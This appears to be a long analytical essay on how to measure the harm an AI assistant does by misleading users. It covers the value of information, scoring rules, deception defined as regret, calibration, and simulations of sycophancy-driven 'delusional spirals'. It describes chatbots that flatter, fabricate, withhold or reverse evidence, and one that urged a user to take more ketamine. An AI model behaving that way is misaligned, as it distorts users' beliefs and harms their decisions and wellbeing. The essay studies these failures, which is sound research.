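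The car example illustrates the argument. At the original prices, buying the 76 cleared cars gains 60,000, and buying the 24 with a warning loses 40,000. A buyer without the report must buy either all of them, for a net gain of 20,000, or none. A buyer with the report can buy only the cleared cars and gain 60,000.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action. Torsell points out that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

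Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that the guarantee holds only if the information is free, getting it does not affect the events on which the choice depends, and the person expects to update by Bayes' rule. Even then, it holds only in expectation under the person's own prior, so a particular piece of information can still mislead them.

One possible counterexample is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the observer is left with 52, 53 and 54, and two of those are even, so the glance supports the false conclusion that the number is even. If the hand is at an even number, the glance supports the false conclusion that it is odd. An observer who can pay 60 cents to bet on "odd" or "even", and gets a dollar back if they are right, will always pick the losing bet after looking. The example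 depends on the observer not knowing exactly what evidence they received. That seems less of a worry with a chatbot, since the user can read the reply on the screen.

A more relevant failure, which Ahmed and Salow mention in a footnote, comes from taking signals at face value. The naive buyer makes this mistake, which is how a message could cost this buyer 1,000. If an assistant always says "clear", its signal has a value of exactly zero at any price. The value of information assumes that the user makes the best possible use of the signal, so it can't measure harm on its own. A measure of harm has to use the payoff that the user actually gets.

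An example in Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) clearly separates the two. Bob is certain of every falsehood. Alice knows this, so she becomes perfectly accurate by asking Bob and believing the opposite. Similarly, an assistant that always reversed the mechanic's report would be worth as much as an honest one to a buyer who knew this, who would gain 600 on average at the original prices. A buyer who didn't know would buy exactly the cars the mechanic had warned about and lose 400 on average.

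### Signals that are better for every decision

The value of a signal depends on the prices, so one policy might be better for one decision and worse for another. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem in the early 1950s that identifies when this can't happen. It uses the idea of a garbling, which is a noisy version of a signal that someone could produce from the original without any other knowledge of the facts. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem, three conditions are equivalent:

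- The signal σ′ is a garbling of the signal σ.
- Every strategy that a person could carry out with σ′ is also possible with σ.
- Every Bayesian, with any prior and any loss function, does at least as well with σ as with σ′.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) contains a proof. The direction that matters most for harm is easy to see, because anyone with the original signal could add the noise themselves and act on the result.

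An assistant whose only information about a car is the mechanic's report can send only that report or a garbling of it. So if buyers know the assistant's policy, no policy is better for them than passing the report on accurately, whatever the prices. Suppose the assistant changes half of the warnings to "clear", and the buyer knows it. After a "clear", the buyer now has a credence of 0.136 that the car is faulty. At the original prices they still buy on a "clear", but their expected gain falls from 600 to 400. When a faulty car is worth −9,000, they no longer trust a "clear" enough to buy, and they lose the report's whole value of 360.

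Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Levinstein compares two ways to learn about whether a baseball team won, starting from a credence of 0.5. Learning who pitched moves the credence to 0.75 or 0.25. The other way has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise reveals nothing. The expected Brier score is lower after learning who pitched (0.1875 against 0.2), but the expected log loss is lower with the 20% chance of learning the result (about 0.55 against 0.56). Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on what the person will use the credence for.

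### From many decisions to one score

A single decision is too narrow a test if the user might act on the same belief in other ways. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed the result of averaging over many decisions, and Levinstein builds up to it from simple cases.

In any choice between two actions, where one is better if a claim is true and the other is better if it is false, only two numbers matter. The threshold t is the credence at which the person switches actions, and the stakes W are the sum of the losses from the two possible mistakes. For the car, refusing a sound one loses tW and buying a faulty one loses (1 − t)W. At the original prices those losses are 1,000 and 3,000, so t = 0.25 and W = 4,000. When a faulty car is worth −9,000, t = 0.1 and W = 10,000.

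Now suppose the buyer has credence c and could face any threshold. If the car is faulty, they make a mistake at every threshold above c, because they would buy. If it is sound, they make a mistake at every threshold below c, because they would refuse. Let m(t) be the weight on threshold t, which is the probability density of facing it multiplied by the expected stakes. Then

loss if faulty = ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, from t = c to t = 1

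loss if sound = ∫ t m(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = c

Schervish proved that these two losses always form a proper scoring rule. The rule is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere, meaning that the person can't exclude any range of thresholds. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule comes from some choice of weights.

The Brier score comes from equal weights. Setting m(t) = 2 for every threshold gives

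loss if faulty = [−(1 − t)²] from c to 1 = (1 − c)²

loss if sound = [t²] from 0 to c = c²

Levinstein gives the example of a bet that pays $2 if a claim is true and is sold at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. The Brier score is the right loss for someone who expects to be offered that bet.

Log loss comes from the weights 1/(t(1 − t)), which turn the integrals into −ln c and −ln(1 − c). These weights are very large near 0 and 1, so log loss suits someone whose most important decisions require near-certainty. No weighting of these decisions produces the plain distance from the truth, because that measure isn't proper.

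This also explains why the payoff measure and the Brier score disagreed about the flattered buyer. Moving from 0.2 to 0.053 changes what the buyer does only at thresholds between those two numbers. There, the flattered buyer purchases the car, with an expected loss of 0.2(1 − t)W, while a buyer who had heard nothing would refuse it, with an expected loss of 0.8tW. The difference is (0.2 − t)W. At a threshold of 0.1 with stakes of 10,000, that is the loss of 1,000 in the table. A threshold of 0.25 is outside the range, so the harm is zero. Averaging over all thresholds with a weight of 2 gives

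∫ 2(0.2 − t) dt, from t = 0.053 to t = 0.2, = (0.2 − 0.053)² = 0.022

This equals the harm measured by the Brier score, so the score can be read as an estimate of what the false belief would cost a buyer whose prices nobody knows yet.

### Deception as regret

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, use a payoff loss to define deception. In their example, Sam is selling a house and can tell Luca about some of its features. Luca updates on what Sam says, using a possibly mistaken model of how Sam chooses what to say, and then decides whether to sign up for a showing. Luca's regret is

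regret = expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward from acting on the updated beliefs

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) This definition follows the general template for harm, with silence as the baseline. It assumes that if Sam had stayed silent, Luca would have acted on the prior instead of asking someone else.

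Regret gives some strange results as a definition of deception. By this definition, an assistant that always says "clear" is neutral toward a naive buyer who would lose 3,000 on a faulty car but deceptive toward one who would lose 9,000, although it tells both the same lie. Like any score for a single message, regret also counts against an honest assistant when it passes on the mechanic's mistakes. These results are less strange if regret is averaged over all the cars and used to measure harm instead.

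The reward can be money or success at a task, but it can also be the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or a combination of the two. Abdulhai and colleagues tested the options by asking 50 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how deceptive a speaker was in short interactions. Each person rated ten interactions in each of three scenarios, for a total of 1,500 ratings. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the ratings.

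| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret did better than task regret in every scenario, so people seem to judge deception more by what the listener ends up believing than by how much worse the listener does as a result. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that both matter, because the combined measure did best. But they fitted the combination by regression, which guarantees that it does at least as well as either measure alone on the data used to fit it. In the house sale, adding task regret raised the share of variation in people's ratings explained only from 45% to 49%. The gain was larger for nutrition advice, from 6% to 14%, but most of the variation was still unexplained.

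They leave open how to judge a case in which a listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter for the decision. In a more extreme case, 30% of one dealer's cars have the fault, but a buyer believes that only 20% do. At the original prices, this buyer would purchase a car and lose 200 on average. An assistant that has not seen the report says the gearbox is certainly faulty, and the buyer walks away. The payoff has improved by 200, but the buyer's credence has gone from 0.1 below the correct value to 0.7 above it. The assistant has helped according to the payoff measure but done serious damage according to any proper score with equal or nearly equal weights.

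In their later work on language models, Abdulhai and colleagues dropped the payoffs from "deceptive regret". *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which studies deception between agents that model one another, keeps the payoffs but changes the comparison, defining regret as the gap between the victim's expected reward and that of a deeper reasoner who can see through the deception. When the assistant reverses every report, the naive buyer loses 400 and the informed buyer gains 600, so this regret is 1,000. If the baseline were the assistant staying silent, the harm would be only 600.

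### Which decisions, and whose stakes?

Averaging over decisions requires a weight for each one. In Levinstein's account, the weights come from the person's own expectations about the choices they will face. A homeowner cares about the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire, but not between one in a million and one in ten million, because only the first difference affects how much insurance to buy. For rain, a person cares mainly about whether their credence is above or below 50%.

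This works well for someone deciding what to find out, which is Levinstein's main application. It works less well for judging harm, because people are often wrong about what they will need to know. Someone might ask out of curiosity whether two drugs interact and be prescribed both a year later. If the weights come from what they expected when they asked, a false answer counts as almost no harm. An evaluator could instead base the weights on the decisions that similar users later faced, but would then need records of those decisions as well as of the users' beliefs.

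Weighting harm by each user's stakes also makes it hard to add up harm across users. Levinstein assumes that each person's utilities are fixed only up to a choice of zero point and unit, so they provide no way to compare one person's loss with another's. Money is a doubtful common unit because it makes misinforming the buyer of an expensive car a greater harm than misinforming the buyer of a cheap one, even if the second buyer has no savings. A score with the same weights for everyone avoids this problem but ignores real differences in what is at stake.

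Levinstein also leaves out, for simplicity, any direct value that people get from their beliefs, such as the pleasure of thinking that their colleagues like them. A measure of harm from sycophancy has to leave this value out, because otherwise it can count flattery as a benefit. For example, if the buyer enjoys believing that the car is sound and would have bought it anyway, a payoff that includes this enjoyment makes a flattering "clear" beneficial.

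The result can even depend on how a decision is described. Buying the car is a bet on the gearbox alone only if nothing else could be wrong with the car. If the brakes and engine could also be faulty, buying it is a bet on a combination of claims, and the weight on the gearbox claim alone changes. Levinstein has no general rule for how finely to divide the possibilities, but leans toward the finest division that the person can think about.

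Finally, some beliefs have almost no bearing on any decision. Levinstein's example is whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, and it seems right that a false belief about that does little harm. But few people will ever make a decision that depends on the age of the universe or the causes of the First World War, and it would seem worse for an assistant to mislead millions of users about these than about the sand. Levinstein can reply that even a remote chance of facing a relevant decision gives a belief some weight, but that weight would still be tiny.

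The alternative is to give beliefs a value of their own, apart from what people do with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach, called epistemic utility theory, which can also treat some claims as more important than others. In its example, a true belief about the fundamental theory of physics is worth 10 and a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park is worth 1. Under this approach, an evaluator can count a false history lesson as a harm even if it affects no decision. But the evaluator has to choose the numbers without any decision to base them on, and users who disagree about what is worth knowing will disagree about how much harm the assistant did.

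## Is it enough that the user ends up calibrated?

One could say that an assistant harms its users if it leaves them miscalibrated. A user is calibrated if, among all the claims to which they give a credence of x, a fraction x are true. Defining harm this way seems to avoid the problem of deciding which beliefs matter, because claims about gearboxes and history can be counted together without weighing their importance.

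The credences in this definition are the user's, whereas much of the research on calibration in language models is about a model's confidence in its own answers. For example, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models report 88% confidence on average but are right 79% of the time.

A well-calibrated assistant doesn't always produce well-calibrated users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They all practised with the same image classifier, which was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its classifications. In a later test without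 the classifier, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. All three groups had started out very overconfident, and the cautious probabilities were closer to how sure a novice should be.

### Splitting the Brier score

Calibration is one part of the Brier score. Sort the cars into groups, so that the buyer has the same credence c in a fault for every car in a group. Let w be the group's share of all cars, r the fraction of the group that is faulty, and b the fault rate for all cars. Then

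Brier score = b(1 − b) + Σ w(c − r)² − Σ w(r − b)²

This follows from the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, which gives r(1 − r) + (c − r)² for each group. The average of r(1 − r) over the groups is b(1 − b) − Σ w(r − b)².

The term b(1 − b) depends only on the cars. The term Σ w(c − r)² is the calibration error, which is zero if the buyer's credence matches the fault rate in every group. The last term, Σ w(r − b)², is the resolution, which lowers the score. It is large when the buyer's credences separate faulty cars from sound ones.

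| What happens | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Honest report | 0 | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| Always "clear", naive buyer | 0.022 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Always "clear", informed buyer | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Half the warnings changed to "clear", informed buyer | 0 | 0.030 | 0.130 |
| Exaggerated report, fully believed | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.120 |
| Reversed report, naive buyer | 0.377 | 0.069 | 0.468 |

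The naive buyer who always hears "clear" thinks each car has a 5% chance of a fault, when 20% of the cars are faulty. This buyer's calibration error of 0.022 accounts for all of the harm relative to silence, so calibration does detect misplaced confidence.

The informed buyer who always hears "clear" gives every car a 20% chance of a fault and is perfectly calibrated. But the assistant had read a report that would have separated most of the faulty cars from the sound ones, and the buyer learned nothing from it. Relative to an honest report, the harm is 0.069, all of it lost resolution. A calibration check can't reveal this kind of harm, because users who know the assistant's policy and allow for it correctly stay calibrated however much information the assistant withholds.

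Calibration error can also rank assistants in the wrong order. An assistant that exaggerates the report causes a larger calibration error (0.029) than one that says "clear" about every car (0.022). Yet the buyer can learn from the exaggerated report which cars to worry about, and its Brier score is much better. Resolution isn't enough on its own either. A naive buyer who hears every report reversed has the same resolution as one who hears the truth, because the credences still separate the two kinds of car, but the wrong way round.

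Calibration and resolution can also change separately in real people. In the blood-cell experiment, the group that saw the cautious probabilities reduced their calibration error from 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose by 0.010, which was not reliably more than in the other groups. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* concludes that these people mostly became less certain about everything, without learning which cells were hard to judge.

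### Why calibration is a poor target

The naive buyer expects one "clear" car in 19 to be faulty and has no reason to suspect otherwise until gearboxes start to fail. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian, meaning one whose credences obey the laws of probability, expects to be well calibrated.

Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, argues that long-run calibration is useless for choosing between coherent forecasters, because each is almost certain that their own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. This holds however much the forecasters disagree now, provided they keep learning how their forecasts turn out.

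He argues that a calibration score is worse than useless over a short run, because it gives forecasters a reason to hedge. They can improve their expected score by ignoring some of their evidence and announcing the more predictable frequency of a larger class. Suppose a forecaster has read the mechanic's reports on 25 cars, 6 with a warning and 19 without. If the forecaster announces the correct probabilities of a fault, 0.667 and 0.053, the observed fault rates will still differ from them by chance, and the expected calibration error is 0.011. If the forecaster ignores the reports and announces 0.2 for every car, chance variation mostly averages out across the single group, and the expected error is only 0.004. With thousands of cars, both errors would be close to zero, so the informative forecasts would still have no advantage.

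An assistant scored on its users' calibration over a few dozen conversations would have the same incentive. It would score best by telling users the base rate and withholding the report.

### Calibration through a text

Assistants usually write paragraphs and don't give a probability for everything a user might later want to know. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for such a text by the forecasts a reader makes from it. In the paper's example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note, gets a text z, and later faces a question x, such as which condition the patient has. A reader function f turns the question and the text into a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated with respect to that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated across all the texts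 and questions.

The function f is a user model, and whether an assistant counts as linguistically calibrated depends on which model is used. An assistant that says "clear" about every car is linguistically calibrated with respect to the informed buyer but not the naive one.

The definition comes in three versions, from strongest to weakest, and each supports a different range of decisions.

| Version | What has to be true | Decisions it supports |
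|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Whenever the reader makes a given complete forecast, each answer is right as often as the forecast implies | Any decision that depends on the answer |
| Classwise | Whenever the reader gives a particular answer a probability of β, that answer is right a fraction β of the time | Decisions that depend only on whether that answer is right |
| Confidence | Whenever the reader's top answer has a probability of β, the top answer is right a fraction β of the time | Whether to accept the top answer or pay a fixed cost to leave the question open |

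The guarantee lets the reader correctly estimate the average loss from acting on the forecasts, as if they knew the true probabilities, so the action that looks best given the forecast is the best on average. A doctor choosing among treatments for three possible conditions needs the distribution version. The classwise version is enough for deciding whether to treat one condition, and the confidence version is enough for deciding whether to accept the leading diagnosis or order another test.

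The confidence version is weak even for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a buyer is 80% sure that each car in one half of a group is sound and 80% sure that each car in the other half is faulty. If 90% of the first half are sound and 70% of the second half are faulty, the buyer's top answer is right 80% of the time, which matches their confidence. But the buyer overestimates the risk of a fault by 10 percentage points in both halves. If the highest risk they would accept is between 10% and 20%, they would turn down cars from the first half that were worth buying.

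Even the strongest guarantee covers only the reader's use of the forecast they have. At the original prices, the naive buyer who always hears "clear" expects to gain 789 per car but actually gains 200. Calibration rules out this kind of gap between expected and actual gains, but it doesn't make up for the report the informed buyer never saw.

Band and colleagues point out that a model could have no calibration error by always expressing a confidence equal to its average accuracy, but this would not help identify its false claims. They therefore train their model with a reward based on log loss, a proper score that depends on resolution as well as calibration.

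### How sure readers are, compared with the model

A language model often has some information about which of its answers are doubtful. Researchers can test how much of this information reaches the reader by comparing the probability the model assigns to its answer with the probability a person assigns to that answer after reading the model's explanation.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people and three models that are now old. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is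 no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for people who saw the models' ordinary explanations:

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers were also worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy in the case of the multiple-choice questions. The lost AUC resembles the mechanic's report in the car example, because the models had information about their own reliability that most readers never got.

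Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's own confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, and both gaps narrowed. People's own answers did not become more accurate, though, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

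Even if the model conveyed its confidence perfectly, many errors would still go undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUC of 0.71, which it describes as typical of the literature. Using this signal to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding 52% of the correct answers.

Words also convey probabilities imprecisely, so a phrase that leaves one reader calibrated may mislead another. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to give a range for how sure an AI system seemed to be of its answer, and collected about 5,000 judgments. For English phrases, the average range ran from 39% to 61%. Japanese speakers gave lower numbers than others to phrases meant to express high certainty,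 while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to phrases meant to express very low certainty.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked models to answer questions in five languages and to include a phrase expressing their certainty. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It hedged most in Japanese, but bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent, which offset the benefit of the extra hedging. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people rely even more on answers with no certainty phrase than on strongly worded ones, so an assistant that doesn't mention its certainty may leave users the most overconfident.

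The largest gap between readers' confidence and the truth is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). GPT-4.1 had to pick puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions, and 210 people then read recorded exchanges and judged whether it had picked the right piece. It was right only 36% of the time. People who saw its original messages put the chance that it was right at 78% on average, and their estimates were no higher for right picks than for wrong ones.

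The researchers then tried rewriting the messages:

| Message | Average estimate that the pick was right | Estimate for right picks minus estimate for wrong picks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | −0.1 points |
| With a precise description of the piece | 67% | 16.8 points |
| With the description, and hedges on wrong picks only | 56% | 27.7 points |
| With the description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 62% | 8.8 points |

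Hedging when the model's confidence was low brought the average estimate closer to the true 36% than the description alone did. But it didn't help people tell right picks from wrong ones, and may have made them worse at it. The model's confidence was no better than chance at separating the two in these exchanges, so hedges based on it could convey little about which picks were right.

People can learn to correct for an assistant's misplaced confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people working with an overconfident AI system accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% after practice. But feedback seems to be essential. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how much they relied on a model's advice to match its reliability when they were told the right answers, but not significantly when they weren't. Without feedback, models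 still changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time in the final rounds. Many people who ask a chatbot a question never find out whether the answer was right, so ordinary use is probably closer to the condition without feedback.

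## Can a perfectly rational user still be harmed?

A conversation can do more damage than a single message, because what the user says in one turn affects what the assistant says in the next. Chandra and colleagues built their model to study "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas during long exchanges with a chatbot. One of their cases is Eugene Torres, an accountant who had never been mentally ill. A few weeks after he began using a chatbot for office work, he was convinced that the universe was fake and that he had to escape. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The user in the model makes no reasoning errors, so that the model can test whether spiraling happens even without poor reasoning.

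### A conversation that feeds on itself

The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each answer. In fact they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their credences. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
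2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines. Each one points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one of the two. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply is whatever report would most raise the user's credence in the opinion they just voiced, true or not.
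4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot supports whichever opinion the user voices, so its policy doesn't favour the falsehood.

A naive user treats every report as impartial, so each one multiplies their odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. Reaching 99% certainty in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1, takes 12 more reports for it than against it (1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130). Chandra and colleagues call reaching this level of certainty a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 100%.

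Spirals are very rare with an impartial chatbot, because the chance that misleading reports ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. At a sycophancy rate of 100%, half of users spiral. The chatbot then only repeats the user's opinions, so its replies contain no information about vaccines. A user who happens to say "dangerous" in the first round moves to a credence of 0.6, which makes them more likely to say it again. With these settings, users end up believing the opinion they voice first about three times in four. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% produces significantly more spirals than impartial replies.

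To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes up reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot also caused spirals, but fewer at every rate, so the feedback between user and chatbot adds to the harm.

Records of real spirals fit this picture, although they can't confirm it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. But the study had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have been just as sycophantic. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) fitted statistical models to the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which user and chatbot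 influence each other fitted much better than one in which the user is the main driver. The largest influence over time was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. The simulated chatbot has no memory, so its spirals can't arise in this way.

### True statements, badly chosen

An obvious safeguard is to stop the chatbot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a "factual" sycophant, which reports whichever of the two true pieces of evidence better supports the user's opinion.

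The table shows how often a report supports the falsehood.

| Opinion the user voices | Impartial reply | Factual sycophantic reply | Fabricating sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The falsehood | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| The truth | 40% | 16% | 0% |

A user with a credence of 0.5 voices each opinion half the time, so a factual sycophant gives them misleading evidence in 40% of rounds, as often as an impartial chatbot does. The rates diverge as the user starts to lean one way. Once a naive user's credence in the falsehood passes 0.71, more than half of what they hear from an always-sycophantic factual chatbot supports it, and their credence tends to keep rising. The model's probabilities imply that about 15% of naive users would spiral with this chatbot, compared with 50% if it could also fabricate.

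Below a sycophancy rate of about 42%, the factual chatbot gives enough impartial replies that its reports favour the truth on balance, even for a user who is nearly certain of the falsehood. Users can still spiral after an unlucky run of evidence, and in the simulations they did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates of 10% and above. Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025 as a rough guide to real systems.

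Economists have long argued that selected truths shouldn't fool a rational audience. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises Grossman and Milgrom's classic argument that rational consumers assume the worst about anything a firm doesn't disclose, so firms have a strong reason to disclose everything. A similar inference protects a user who knows for certain that the chatbot is a factual sycophant. Suppose this user says that vaccines are dangerous. A supporting report shows only that at least one of the two pieces of evidence was supportive, so its likelihood ratio is 0.84/0.64, about 1.3, instead of 1.5. An opposing report shows that both pieces were opposed, with a ratio of 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 in favour of the truth. A user who makes these corrections will approach the truth over a long conversation, even though every reply is slanted.

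### How much can an informed user lose?

Like real users, the informed user in the simulation doesn't know the assistant's exact policy, and at first considers every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

This user spirals much less often than the naive one, but significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate is between 10% and 50%. From 60% upward, spirals become less common, because the user can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with contradictory opinions. If the chatbot is also limited to true statements, spirals are more common than with an impartial chatbot at all rates from 20% upward. For informed users, the factual chatbot is more dangerous than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect in a selection of real facts.

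These increases have to be small, for a reason that doesn't depend on the simulation. Let L be the user's odds on the falsehood, which start at 1. A message m multiplies them by P(m | falsehood)/P(m | truth), where the user has averaged both probabilities over the policies they still consider possible. Suppose that the user's prior over policies is correct, meaning that each kind of chatbot is as common as the user thinks. Then, since vaccines are in fact safe, message m arrives with probability P(m | truth), and the expected value of the new odds is

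Σ P(m | truth) × L × P(m | falsehood)/P(m | truth) = L × Σ P(m | falsehood) = L

So the odds rise in some conversations and fall in others, but their average stays at 1. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Now stop each conversation as soon as the odds reach 99, and let f be the fraction that get there. The average is still 1 and no odds are negative, so

99 × f ≤ 1, which means f ≤ 1/99, or about 1%

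This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as "quite tight" in practice. The true probability is usually a little lower than the bound because the odds jump past the threshold, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. For example, a naive user's model of the source happens to be correct when the chatbot is impartial, and their odds jump from 86 to 130. Their chance of a spiral is therefore 1/130, the 0.8% calculated above.

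The limit depends on the user's initial belief. A user who starts out 90% sure of the falsehood has odds of 9 to 1, and 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, so their chance of reaching 99% can be as high as 9/99, or about 9%.

The limit also applies only to the average over the user's prior, so an informed user might spiral more than 1% of the time at one sycophancy rate if they do so less often at others. This fits the published graphs, whose scale ends at 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users, according to the news site PPC Land. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a similar bound in statistics also applies only to the average, and that the error rate for a particular effect size can be higher.

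A user with an inaccurate prior has weaker protection. If they initially give the chatbot's actual policy a credence of w, that policy contributes at least w times its spiral rate to the average, so its spiral rate can't exceed 1/(99w). This limit is about 2% when w is one half and 20% when w is 1 in 20. A naive user gives sycophancy no credence, so there is no limit. A rational user can therefore suffer frequent spirals only if they thought the chatbot's actual policy unlikely, or were already leaning toward the falsehood.

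However, more spirals don't always mean more expected harm. A user who starts at 0.5 and hears nothing never spirals, so even an impartial chatbot causes more spirals than silence does, although it brings most users close to the truth. Good's result on the value of information implies that an informed user with a correct prior can't expect to lose by listening. A sycophantic chatbot does harm compared with an impartial one, because it causes extra spirals, but it could still leave informed users better off on average than silence would.

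Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple model of slanted advice to explain why chatting with a sycophantic AI brought people's choices closer together in their experiment. In the model, the AI slants its evidence the way the user leans, and the user subtracts the slant they expect. If users expect the right amount of slant, those who lean opposite ways are left with the same unslanted evidence and move toward each other. They move apart only if the slant is greater than they expected.

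The experiment provides some support for this. Among people who used AI at least weekly, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing sides by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 among less frequent users. We would expect this if people learn from experience how much flattery to subtract, but frequent users may differ in other ways. The same chatbot also reduced people's errors on tasks with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations relative to having no chat, so it helped them by that measure.

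Users can also protect themselves by checking answers, but the way they check may encourage sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is sycophantic for some answers, even though the company gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check all answers at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate, moving answers away from what users believe. In this model, no pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the company's best policy.

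### Persuading someone who knows the policy

Chandra and colleagues compare their informed user to the judge in an example from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants each verdict to be correct. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence, the judge acquits everyone.

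The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows which method the prosecutor chose. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the investigation implicates someone, the judge's credence in that person's guilt rises to 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people, knowing that half of them are innocent.

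The judge's average credence is still 0.3, because it is 0.5 for 60 defendants and 0 for the other 40. A Bayesian who knows the prosecutor's policy can never expect their credence to rise or fall on average. But the prosecutor can control how often the judge's credence reaches the threshold for conviction, and each verdict depends only on whether it does.

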